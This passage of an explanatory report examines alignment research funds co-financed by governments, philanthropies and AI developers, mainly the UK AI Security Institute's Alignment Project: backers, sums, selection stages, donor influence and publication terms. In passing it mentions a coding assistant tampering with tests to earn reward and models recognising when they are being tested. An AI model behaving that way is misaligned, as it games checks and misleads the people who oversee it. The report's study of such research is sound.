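# Alignment research funds financed jointly by governments, philanthropies and AI developers

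## What jointly financed alignment funds are and what is disputed about them

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight. Some of the money for it comes from funds that AI developers finance jointly with a government, a philanthropy or both. AI developers are companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The main example of such a fund is the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. These funds pay people outside the companies to work on a problem that the companies' products create. People disagree about whether the companies get a say over the research, a better reputation or both in return.

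### Why public funders and developers pool money

A model learns its behaviour in training, and its developer cannot simply write down how it should act. A coding assistant rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent failures like this, and much worse ones in more capable systems. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK AI Security Institute asked applicants in 2025 how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

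Some alignment research is theoretical and needs little equipment. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists computational complexity theory, game theory and cryptography among the Alignment Project's subjects. But testing an idea on a large model takes a lot of computing power, and often requires closer access to the model than a paying customer gets. Developers control most of both. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent that much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. By 2024 industry was producing 90 percent of notable AI models. Governments also have trouble getting access. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reports that AISI's own tests of leading models had suffered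 from a lack of direct access to training data and to weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

A public funder that brings in developers can offer researchers things it could not easily buy. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, promised the Alignment Project up to £5 million in computing credits, an in-kind (non-cash) contribution. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced" and argued that closing the gaps would take governments, industry and philanthropists together.

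OpenAI says it gave because outside teams can pursue ideas that do not fit any one company's plans, and because today's dominant methods may fail. It gave through AISI because AISI already had a grantmaking process and expert-reviewed proposals.

Another of the government's motives is to increase AI adoption. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from February 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described trust as one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said that alignment research tackles it. Because the public partner in such a fund shares this interest with the companies, it is only partly a counterweight to them.

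### The three funds

The Alignment Project started with about £15 million in funding and now has more than £27 million. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic have backed it since its launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. Its other backers include public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia and several philanthropies.

The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and is worth a little over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists its supporters as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors. The fund has no government partner. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the four developers, now runs it.

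Google DeepMind announced the newest fund in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). It offers up to $10 million for research on the safety of many AI agents interacting with one another. The partners are Google's philanthropic arm Google.org, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the non-profit Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research agency.

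### Two ways of combining money

How much a donor can steer a joint fund depends heavily on how the funders combine their contributions. Suppose several donors raise £10 million, and one of them, a developer, gives £2 million. That is a fifth of the total, roughly OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project. A hundred teams apply for £500,000 each, so there is money for twenty.

In a common pot, the donors merge their contributions and one body decides how to spend it all. Suppose that body is an expert panel on which the developer has no seat, and it ranks the hundred applications and funds the top twenty. The developer's £2 million pays for a fifth of every project, but the developer chose none of them. Without that money, the panel would have funded only the top sixteen, so the effect of the developer's contribution is to fund the projects ranked seventeenth to twentieth.

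The developer still has influence. Before signing, it can ask for a call for proposals that omits awkward topics, and afterwards it can decline to give again. Officials who hope for a second round of funding will know this even if no one mentions it.

In co-ordinated funding, the donors share a call for proposals but each may judge and pay for projects separately. In this example, the developer reads the applications itself and chooses four. It controls those four completely and has no veto over the other sixteen. Its influence on selection depends on how far its taste differs from the panel's, so it isn't always exactly a fifth. If the developer's four choices are all in the panel's top sixteen, the remaining £8 million funds the rest of the top twenty, and the same twenty teams get money as under the common pot. If it chooses the teams that the panel ranked 40th, 55th, 60th and 71st, they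 displace the teams ranked 17th to 20th. Teams that know a developer will be reading may also tone down what they propose, which could affect all hundred applications.

Under either arrangement, a donor that gives its one-fifth share as cloud credits instead of cash can support only computing. This favours experiments over theory, even if the donor never looks at an application.

Not all existing funds are clearly either co-ordinated funding or a common pot. AISI's guidance told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", which is co-ordinated funding, but OpenAI describes its grant much as if it had gone into a common pot. The multi-agent fund is co-ordinated. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* tells applicants that whichever party pays for a project may attach its own limits. The AI Safety Fund,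 which has a single administrator, looks closer to a common pot.

### Four questions that people run together

Whether company money influences the research is three separate questions, and whether the company gains standing from giving is a fourth. Each requires different evidence, and the answers can differ.

Selection influence is a donor's effect on which applicants get funding. The best evidence of it would be an independent panel's ranking in which strong proposals went unfunded after a donor gave its views, particularly proposals that threatened the donor's business. Awards that followed the panel's ranking would be strong evidence against it. A list of winners alone is weak evidence because it omits the rejected applicants. The fact that a winner once worked with a donor is also weak evidence, since the field is small.

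A donor that takes no part in selecting projects could still have agenda influence, meaning influence over which questions the fund invites researchers to study. The call for proposals and its drafts may show signs of this, such as topics disappearing after a company joined, or a closer match to the company's own research than in calls from funders that take no company money. The case for influence is weaker if the call predates the donor or if purely public programmes ask for the same work. The multi-agent fund shows why this is hard to judge. Its organisers name three papers that inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. A Google idea plainly helped shape the agenda, but so did ideas from a public agency and a charity, and the topic might well have been included without Google's money.

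Output influence is a donor's effect on what funded researchers conclude or publish. A contract that lets the donor block or delay a paper would be direct evidence that the donor has the means to exert it. It would be stronger evidence if the donor used that power, or if a researcher's conclusions shifted in the donor's favour after the grant began. Contracts that guarantee free publication and published findings that embarrass the donor are evidence against output influence. The UK AI Security Institute left applicants some uncertainty about publication restrictions, answering in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that these would depend on the funding source and the type of project.

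Funders can influence research through their choice of whom to fund or by changing what funded researchers report, and the two are easily confused. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds only scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. The published record is skewed even though every scientist reports honestly. A gap between company-funded and other results therefore does not show that anyone pressured a researcher. Telling the two kinds of influence apart requires following the same researchers before and after they take the money.

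Legitimacy is the trust or approval that a company gains from being seen as a partner in public research, whether or not it has any influence. The natural test is to tell some people that a company co-finances a government programme, tell others nothing, and compare how much each group trusts the company. Higher trust in the first group would be evidence of a legitimacy effect, while equal or lower trust would be evidence against it. If a company told legislators who were considering new rules about its donation, that would show that it values the effect, but not that the effect exists. When ministers talk about public confidence, they mean trust in AI generally, which could rise without benefiting any particular company.

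### The main positions

Three positions recur. They are less opposed than they sound, because each mostly addresses a different question from the four above.

OpenAI says its grant does not "influence the existing process" and only raises the number of already-vetted projects that the fund can support. AISI already had expert-reviewed proposals when OpenAI announced the grant, so the new money could fund projects further down the list without changing the ranking. If that is what happened, the argument is a good one about selection in that round. It does not apply to Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, which were backers before anyone had applied, and it does not settle whether company money could influence the agenda of a later programme. It also assumes additionality, meaning that the extra research would not have happened without the contribution. If the government or a philanthropy would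 otherwise have paid for the same projects, the company's contribution mainly saved the other funders money.

The second position is that company money steers research agendas even when the rules are sound. The closest precedent is a dispute over an AI fairness programme that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) financed jointly with Amazon. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reported that NSF said Amazon would play no role in selecting proposals. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, still objected. He wanted public money for such work and did not believe that industry could make up for a lack of it without corrupting the process. However, Benkler was writing about AI ethics, not alignment.

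Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, argue more broadly that industry funding distorts academic work "regardless of intentionality". They compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose Council for Tobacco Research had eminent scientific advisers and gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent investigators, mostly for research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The example doesn't quite fit the claim about clean rules, because industry lawyers usually decided on the grants and turned down proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) raises a more relevant worry by repeating Abdalla and Abdalla's finding that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. A panel with no company seat may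 therefore still consist largely of people with company ties.

One objection to the comparison with tobacco companies is that they funded research that drew attention away from their product, whereas alignment research examines faults in the developers' own product. The counterargument is that developers may favour the faults they can fix before release. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes corporate AI research as concentrating on alignment and testing before deployment, with less attention to problems such as bias in systems already in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), based on 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, warns that this neglect leaves safeguards for deployed systems to separate efforts within companies. Both concern research that companies do themselves, so neither shows that company grants steer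 outside researchers toward the same topics.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses donations by Anthropic's staff to safety non-profits. It suggests that if donors share an employer, a social circle and a financial interest, their separate choices may favour organisations whose work is compatible with the company's continued growth, even if nobody tells them where to give. It predicts that within five years, organisations that have recommended binding limits on AI development will see below-average growth in funding.

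The third position is that companies can buy a good reputation for little money, whatever the rules. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that supporting academics gives companies an "appearance of legitimacy" that in-house research lacks. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a 1990 cigarette liability trial in Mississippi, where jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the tobacco council had supported. They also report that some non-company members of the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped to found in 2016, came to think that their presence mainly served to make the companies look legitimate. Both works are about technology companies' funding and partnerships in general, and neither examines a jointly financed alignment fund.

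Journalists have addressed the Alignment Project more directly. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called its £27 million "a rounding error" beside spending on AI development and questioned how seriously its backers took it. City AM wrote that reliance on corporate partners raised questions about independence, but named no critic who had raised them. The sums are small for the donors. OpenAI's $7.5 million was less than a thousandth of one percent of the $850 billion valuation that Quinn reported it was close to securing. But the donation's small size doesn't show that it improved OpenAI's reputation, and the same sum can matter a great deal to the researchers who receive it.

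Some organisations in the field avoid funding that could make them look partial. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality" (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI capabilities, does accept money from large developers.

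## Who paid for the Alignment Project and what became of it

The influence a company could have over a joint fund depends partly on how much of the money it supplied. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is public, as is an upper limit on the contribution from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The project's announcements give no figure for Anthropic or Microsoft.

### From £15 million to £27 million

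The government launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with "over £15 million" and nine backers besides AISI. The fund offered researchers grants of up to £1 million each, computing credits from AWS, and venture capital for start-ups that wanted to sell alignment products. It also invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join later by contributing any of the three.

On 27 November, Irving (2025), then AISI's chief scientist, appealed on Bluesky for donors to fill a funding gap of £13–17 million. Irving wrote that the gap arose because the alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications and found about 100 very promising. Three weeks later, in a parliamentary answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) still described a consortium distributing "up to £15m".

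The Alignment Project's funding grew by £12 million in February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The new backers were OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. AISI announced the first 60 awards at the same time, to projects in eight countries. It did not say whether the new backers supplied all of the £12 million or some earlier backers gave more.

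### What each backer gave

In the table, "not stated" means that the announcements by AISI, the government and the partners cited here give no details.

| Backer | Type | Joined | What it gave | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government | Founder | Grants and staff time | Not stated |
| UK Research and Innovation | UK public research funder | Launch | Not stated | Not stated |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | UK public research agency | Launch | Not stated | Not stated |
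| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Canadian government and a research charity | Launch | Grants for Canadian projects | Up to C$1 million |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Australian government | February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| AWS | AI developer | Launch | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | AI developer | Launch | Reportedly computing resources | Not stated |
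| OpenAI | AI developer | February 2026 | Grant | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) |
| Microsoft | AI developer | February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy | Launch | Not stated | Not stated |
| Halcyon Futures | Non-profit funder | Launch | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropic fund | February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
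| Renaissance Philanthropy | Non-profit | February 2026 | Help with administering OpenAI's grant; any money of its own not stated | Not stated |
| Safe AI Fund | Venture capital firm | Launch | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sympatico Ventures | Venture capital firm | February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

The biggest unknown is how much AISI itself contributed. Ministers have given Parliament only the total. Narayan (2026) updated the earlier answer to "up to £27m" without dividing it among donors, so these figures don't show whether most of the money was public or private. That matters a lot for a fund that carries a government's name. Australia's contribution is just as unclear. Australia's AI Safety Institute's *About us* covers its international partnerships and its research, but not the Alignment Project.

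Canada's contribution is much better documented, and it shows that at least some of the money never went into a shared fund. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, wrote that the contribution was specifically for Canadian research. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute pays it through CIFAR, so two of the names on the official list of backers represent a single contribution. According to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, four Canadian projects will each receive C$165,000 for one year and may be funded for a second. The first year costs C$660,000, and the rest of the C$1 million would cover a second year for only two of the four at the same rate.

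Anthropic may not have contributed any cash. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch that AWS and Anthropic would provide computing resources. AISI's guidance for applicants named only AWS, though AISI later told them it had a computing budget with "AWS and other providers". The project's website now also offers API credits, which pay for running a company's models over the internet. Anthropic and several other backers sell that service, so the credits don't establish what Anthropic gave.

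OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the February increase, which leaves £6.4 million from everyone else. If the increase includes everything Microsoft gave, Microsoft gave at most £6.4 million, and less if any of the other new funders contributed.

In-kind contributions are hard to compare with grants. AWS presumably values its credits at the prices it charges customers, which are higher than what it costs AWS to supply the computing. The credits are worth their full face value to a researcher who would otherwise have bought the same computing, but they may be worth almost nothing to a theorist. Unused credits cost AWS very little, which is one reason to read "up to £5 million" as a limit.

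Venture capital differs from both because the investors get something back. AISI told applicants that for-profit companies might receive investment in exchange for an equity stake, while universities and non-profits would typically receive grants. A venture firm on the list of backers may therefore be hoping for a return. Researchers from AISI's alignment team also helped shortlisted applicants develop their proposals and could support them throughout their projects, but no price has been published for their time.

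The four developers on the list are also financially linked in pairs, since Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A finding that hurt sales of Anthropic's models could therefore cost Amazon money, and the same is true of OpenAI and Microsoft. Having both pairs in the fund probably makes it harder for either one to turn the research against its rival. It provides much less protection where all four want the same thing, for example if they all prefer research on fixes to research that supports limits on development.

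### What OpenAI's £5.6 million amounts to

OpenAI's grant makes up about 21% of the £27 million fund and about 47% of the £12 million added in February.

If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the Canadian awards come to roughly £90,000 each for the first year. OpenAI's grant would cover about 12 projects at the average award, or five at the £1 million maximum with some money left over.

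These figures depend on what the £27 million includes, and AISI has not published a breakdown that shows this. AWS's credits make the biggest known difference. The table below assumes that AWS provides the full £5 million and that the rest of the total went to the 60 projects.

| | Credits included in the £27 million | Credits on top of the £27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total including credits | £27 million | £32 million |
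| OpenAI's share of that total | 21% | 18% |
| OpenAI's and AWS's combined share | 39% | 33% |
| Average award, leaving out credits | £367,000 | £450,000 |
| Projects OpenAI's grant would cover | About 15 | About 12 |

The limited evidence favours the right-hand column. Davidson said the fund would provide the AWS credits "in addition" to its £15 million, and AISI told applicants that the £15 million was available to distribute to successful proposals. But both descriptions date from August 2025, and AISI may have counted differently when it calculated the new total.

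In either case, OpenAI and AWS together account for a third or more of the resources if researchers use all of AWS's credits. Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions would add to that. The developers' combined share is therefore probably well above the one-fifth that OpenAI's grant alone provides. If researchers use few of the credits, the known company share falls towards a fifth.

It is also unclear how much money has actually gone to projects. In February the government said that over £27 million was "available", and in March the minister used the phrase "up to". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later went further, writing on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that "over £27 million were awarded to over 60 projects" in the first round. Most of an award isn't paid immediately. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, so a project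 that stops early may never receive its full grant.

A rough check based on Irving's appeal gives a lower total than the £27 million reported. Adding the £13–17 million gap to the original £15 million gives £28–32 million. If that was the cost of funding all of the roughly 100 promising proposals, they averaged about £300,000 each, and 60 of them would have cost around £18 million, £9 million less than the reported total. The more expensive proposals may have won more often, or the £27 million may include credits, venture capital or running costs. It is hard to say which without a list of amounts by project and donor, and the estimate of 12 projects is only an order of magnitude.

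### Would the research have happened anyway?

Irving's appeal is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that its money funded research that would otherwise have gone unfunded, because he made it almost three months before the company's announcement and described a shortage of money for proposals that AISI had already reviewed. The February increase was slightly less than even the lower estimate of the shortage. AISI funded 60 of the 101 proposals it had shortlisted, so worthwhile projects probably remained, although some of the other 41 may have been rejected on their merits.

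That makes it likely that OpenAI's contribution let the fund support more projects in its first round. It is weaker evidence that the contribution increased the total amount of alignment research worldwide.

Another donor might have answered the appeal. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, had the means. Its head of AI grantmaking reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. OpenAI's $7.5 million is around 2% of the 2025 figure. But Coefficient Giving also wrote that staff time was its main constraint, and that it expected to keep turning down many good proposals. A funder short of staff could easily pass over a dozen mid-sized academic projects. AISI had already assessed them, so a contribution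 through AISI may have supported more work that would otherwise have gone unfunded than the sums alone suggest.

Researchers might also have done some of the work with other money. An established professor can often move a promising idea onto an existing grant, while a small team without salaries may have to drop it. OpenAI might have spent the $7.5 million on other outside safety research, in which case its gift moved money between projects without adding to total funding.

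The best available test would be to follow the shortlisted applicants who were not funded. If most of them carried out similar projects within a year or two, the extra money mainly replaced what other funders would have spent. OpenAI's claim would be much stronger if most of them dropped the work. AISI could do this with its own records, leaving out proposals that its reviewers had rejected on quality.

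It is harder to judge what difference AWS and Anthropic made, because they gave before there was a list of unfunded proposals. Their contributions may have helped to attract applicants and later donors, or AISI may have launched much the same programme without them. AWS's contribution is more likely to have made a difference where a project needed large experiments that its university could not pay for than where researchers already had enough computing and used Amazon's instead.

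### The second round

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* also told prospective applicants to expect one then. By 13 August AISI had changed the notice on the project's website to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes.

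The notice gives no reason, doesn't rule out a later round, and doesn't say whether the companies would contribute to the other programmes. According to the website, over £27 million went to the first round, which suggests that a second would have needed new contributions. This doesn't show that AISI asked for them or that any donor refused.

The change matters because a second round would have been a useful test of influence. OpenAI and Microsoft joined after the first call for proposals had closed, so a second call would have allowed a comparison between the topics AISI invited before and after they joined. It would also have shown which companies chose to give again.

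### The move to Resolution

Several of the people behind the fund left AISI in 2026 to start a non-profit. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* about leaving for family reasons and to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area. Irving called AISI a favourite job so far, planned to stay on as an adviser, and did not mention the second round. Neither Irving's account nor AISI's notice connects the departures with the cancelled plans for the summer.

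The new organisation launched in June as Sequent and soon renamed itself Resolution. It listed among its founders Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team, along with staff from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. More researchers from the AISI team were due to join. The founders said that team had run "the £30m Alignment Project". The official figure is £27 million, so they either rounded it up or included something it leaves out.

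Resolution does its own research, emphasizing mathematical theory and the use of AI to speed up the work. Its founders considered joining an AI developer but decided against it. They wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found alignment was harder than hoped, and they thought safety teams inside companies had converged on too few approaches. The second reason resembles OpenAI's case for funding outside researchers, but Resolution had no AI developer among its funders when it began.

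Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in the week of 10 July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving described the grant as its largest ever for AI safety.

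The whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift. Resolution's base grant is three times that, and the full grant is more than four times. Philanthropic funding had grown quickly. Transformer had estimated that Open Philanthropy spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, so the British fund looked like a substantial addition when it launched.

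This weakens the argument that alignment research outside the companies has to rely on their money, but it doesn't remove the need for something like the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's grant pays for building one large organisation, while the British fund spread its money over 60 projects, many of them in universities. Resolution plans to pass some of its grant on to outside alignment researchers and the field's shared infrastructure, but it describes the budget for this as small.

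Future philanthropic money may also have ties to developers. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from a mixture of sources, and expects that much new philanthropy may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Because these gifts would come from a foundation or from individuals, a fund's list of backers might not include any companies, but the donors' wealth would still depend heavily on how well OpenAI and Anthropic do.

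## How the Alignment Project chose projects and what it asked of grantees

AI developers supplied perhaps a third or more of the Alignment Project's resources. Whether that gave them a say in the awards depends on who read the applications, made the final choice and signed the contracts with researchers. AISI published rules on all three in the summer of 2025. The rules allowed donors more influence over the awards than OpenAI's description of its own grant suggests, but AISI's account of the first round doesn't mention any donor using it.

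### From first form to award

The average award was roughly £450,000. A university team's lead applicant needed an employment contract with the university for the whole grant period, which stopped most doctoral students from leading a bid. AISI then checked the university's legal registration and finances and looked for signs of fraud.

Even at this early stage, the UK AI Security Institute gave its funding partners rights over applicants. Applicants had to give both the institute and the partners whatever information they needed for these checks, and either could remove applicants who failed them. In principle a developer could have used this right to remove a critic, but it would have needed a pretext, because the checks concern matters like insolvency. Developers were more likely to benefit by learning early what outside researchers planned to do, since applicants also allowed the partners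 to process the data in their forms.

The team next submitted an expression of interest. This was short: up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, plus five earlier publications or other outputs. AISI researchers called research sponsors judged it on five criteria, all of which it had to pass:

- relevance to the project's aims
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget
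- innovation, meaning more than a small step beyond existing work
- actionability, meaning clear outputs and a route to their use
- the team's ability to deliver, and whether its budget was reasonable

Under actionability, AISI asked how the research would fit "industry or regulatory needs" for developing or deploying AI safely. A tool that developers could adopt meets this criterion easily. A project meant to show that a popular safety method cannot work is harder to justify by industry's needs, though applicants could argue that regulators need to know.

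AISI planned to spend a week on this stage, from 10 to 17 September, which meant judging over 110 of the more than 800 applications each day. AISI has not published how many sponsors shared the work. Reading short forms quickly may well have favoured people the sponsors already knew of, which matters because many established researchers in the field have worked with a developer.

Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with one of the sponsors. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the sponsor could advise on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and would check the final version before the team submitted it. The sponsor then left the process to avoid what AISI called "advocacy bias". A separate panel reviewed the full applications and made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. When AISI announced the awards in February 2026,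 it referred instead to expert reviewers and a "moderation board", which are probably the same two bodies. AISI did not name the members of either.

| Stage | Who judged | Entered | Passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | AISI's research sponsors, after eligibility checks | 800+ | 101 | At most 13% |
| Full application | Panel and selection board, possibly with individual funders | 101 | 60 | 59% |
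| Whole process | | 800+ | 60 | At most 7.5% |

Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's own researchers did most of the selecting. They rejected about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications at the first stage, so the panel could choose only among the 101 proposals that AISI had already picked. A donor that wanted to keep a whole topic out of the fund would have had to influence the call for proposals or AISI's staff, because a vote at the end would have had little effect.

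The panel's independence was also narrow. AISI promised that the panel would be independent of the research sponsors but made no such promise about donors, so a panel member employed by Anthropic or Amazon would have satisfied the rule as written.

### Common pot or co-ordinated funding?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that each funder might review and score applications by its own criteria, and that final decisions would follow from "this review(s)". An earlier version of the guidance, which listed AWS and Anthropic as the only developers backing the fund, already contained this clause, so AISI didn't add it for OpenAI or Microsoft.

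AISI partly explained the clause in its answers to applicants' questions, writing that "certain funders" might apply "additional scoring methodologies". The word "additional" suggests that a funder's scores would supplement the five criteria. If so, a donor could have rejected a proposal that AISI's reviewers liked, or chosen between two good ones, but it could not easily have approved one that failed AISI's criteria.

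Several other rules only make sense if different funders were paying for different projects. For-profit companies could apply because certain funders would accept them, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in the official grant listing that the funding partners would set extra terms for these applicants. AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, while projects across the programme could run for six to 24 months. The contract would be between the host organisation and "the funder(s)", who could end the grant or ask for some of the money back if the project failed.

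DSIT, AISI's parent department, published a standard grant agreement for the Alignment Project and said it applied only to projects that DSIT funds. It warned that other partners might issue separate agreements with different terms. At least one partner, Canada, kept its money separate.

Other evidence suggests that the donors pooled their money. Everyone applied through one government website, and AISI ran the first stage for all the donors and announced the 60 awards as a single list. The ELLIS Institute, a German research centre whose researchers won an award to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them, named DSIT as its funder. Its grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. AISI had recommended four to six months for its own projects, and the schedule in DSIT's standard agreement has room for only six monthly payments. DSIT may have relaxed its recommendation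 after seeing the proposals, or it may have been distributing other donors' money under its own name, which would be consistent with pooled funding.

The rules therefore describe co-ordinated funding with a shared first stage. In practice, some donors may have merged their money with DSIT's while others kept theirs separate.

AWS is a special case because it gave computing credits. AISI told applicants they could ask for computing as part of their award, but that details on allocating AWS credits would follow "in due course". AWS has little influence beyond the general tilt towards experiments if AISI hands out the credits, but if AWS approves each request, it can decide which projects run at full scale, even if it never scored an application.

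### OpenAI's denial and the date of its gift

The clause is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its funding did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The two are compatible if OpenAI had the right to score applications and chose not to use it. On a strained reading, they are compatible even if OpenAI did use it, because scoring by individual funders was already part of the process, and a company could have picked its favourites from the shortlist without changing how the process worked. The natural meaning of OpenAI's sentence is that it left the choice to AISI. OpenAI has a reason to be accurate, because AISI's staff would know if that was false.

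OpenAI could have chosen anywhere from none to roughly a fifth of the funded projects, depending on whether its money went into a common pot or it judged the proposals itself. This rough estimate assumes that every award was £450,000. At that size, the fund's original £15 million would have paid for 33 of the 101 shortlisted projects, and the money added in February for another 27, about 12 of them covered by OpenAI's grant. If the money was pooled, the board's ranking determined all 12, whereas OpenAI could have picked any 12 of the 68 projects that the original money did not cover if it judged the proposals itself.

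The timing supports OpenAI. The main steps were:

- 10 September 2025: deadline for expressions of interest
- 15 October: deadline for full applications
- 5 to 19 November: planned date for decisions
- 27 November: Irving's public appeal for money to fill the gap
- mid-December: the government still describes the fund as worth up to £15 million
- 19 February 2026: OpenAI announces its grant, according to Business Today (2026), and the UK government publishes its press release

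OpenAI was not a public backer when researchers wrote their applications, so they had no reason to tailor them to OpenAI. AISI's sponsors had also narrowed the applications to 101 long before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI could have influenced that first cut only through private talks in September, two months before Irving was publicly asking for donors.

The dates are weaker evidence about the last cut, from 101 to 60. Irving's appeal mentioned 100 or so promising applications, which matches the shortlist rather than the final list, and the panel may or may not have finished ranking the full proposals by then. OpenAI must also have agreed to give some time before it announced the grant, but neither it nor AISI has published that date. In December, a month after AISI had planned to make its decisions, the government gave a figure of £15 million, which suggests that the new money was not yet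 firm. OpenAI probably joined after the panel had finished its work, in which case it could have influenced only which of the reviewed proposals the extra money would fund.

None of this applies to Anthropic and AWS, which had the right to score applications throughout the round.

A reader could answer most of these questions with three records: the board's ranking of the 101 proposals, a list of who paid for each project, and the agreement under which OpenAI gave its money. There may be two such agreements, because Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer that grant. DSIT is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and its grantees agree in advance that it may publish their contracts with confidential details removed. It could therefore publish a list of the projects it pays for, and the contract for each, without asking anyone's permission.

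### Who owns the results and who can publish them

The terms of DSIT's agreement are the best available guide to how much funders can influence what a team produces once it has been selected and funded. They bind grantees to DSIT and not to any company, and a developer that paid a grantee directly could have set stricter or looser terms.

Grantees own the intellectual property they create, but they give DSIT a free, permanent and worldwide licence to use it, which DSIT can pass on to others. The licence's stated purpose is to support other projects, but the agreement defines "use" broadly enough to include publishing the material and selling products that contain it. If a grantee invents a better way to detect deception in a model, DSIT could let Anthropic or OpenAI use the method without paying the grantee.

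That is a real commercial benefit to developers, who are the obvious users of alignment methods, but it gives them no control over what a researcher finds. The licence is non-exclusive, so a donor can't use it to keep a method from its rivals. It also makes a grantee's results somewhat harder to suppress, because DSIT could publish them itself. The licence would be more worrying in a company's own agreement, because the company would hold these rights and could decide whom to share them with.

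Applicants asked AISI whether they would need approval to publish. AISI said this would be decided case by case. Ordinary grant reporting rules would usually apply, but projects with venture capital might face limits on sharing commercial or sensitive information. AISI advised researchers to clarify any requirements with their funder "before disseminating results".

There are good reasons for some limits on publication. A paper on how to make a model evade its safeguards could help people misuse it, and a few weeks' notice would let the developer fix the flaw. But a funder that learns of a damaging result in advance can also prepare its response, ask for softer wording or try to delay the paper until after a product launch. The usual protection is a contract that lets the funder comment within a fixed period and then leaves the decision to the researcher, but AISI's answers did not promise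 one.

DSIT's own agreement is more reassuring. It contains no requirement to get approval for a paper, and it lets grantees charge the cost of publishing and publicising their results to the grant. Two of its clauses could still make a cautious researcher hesitate:

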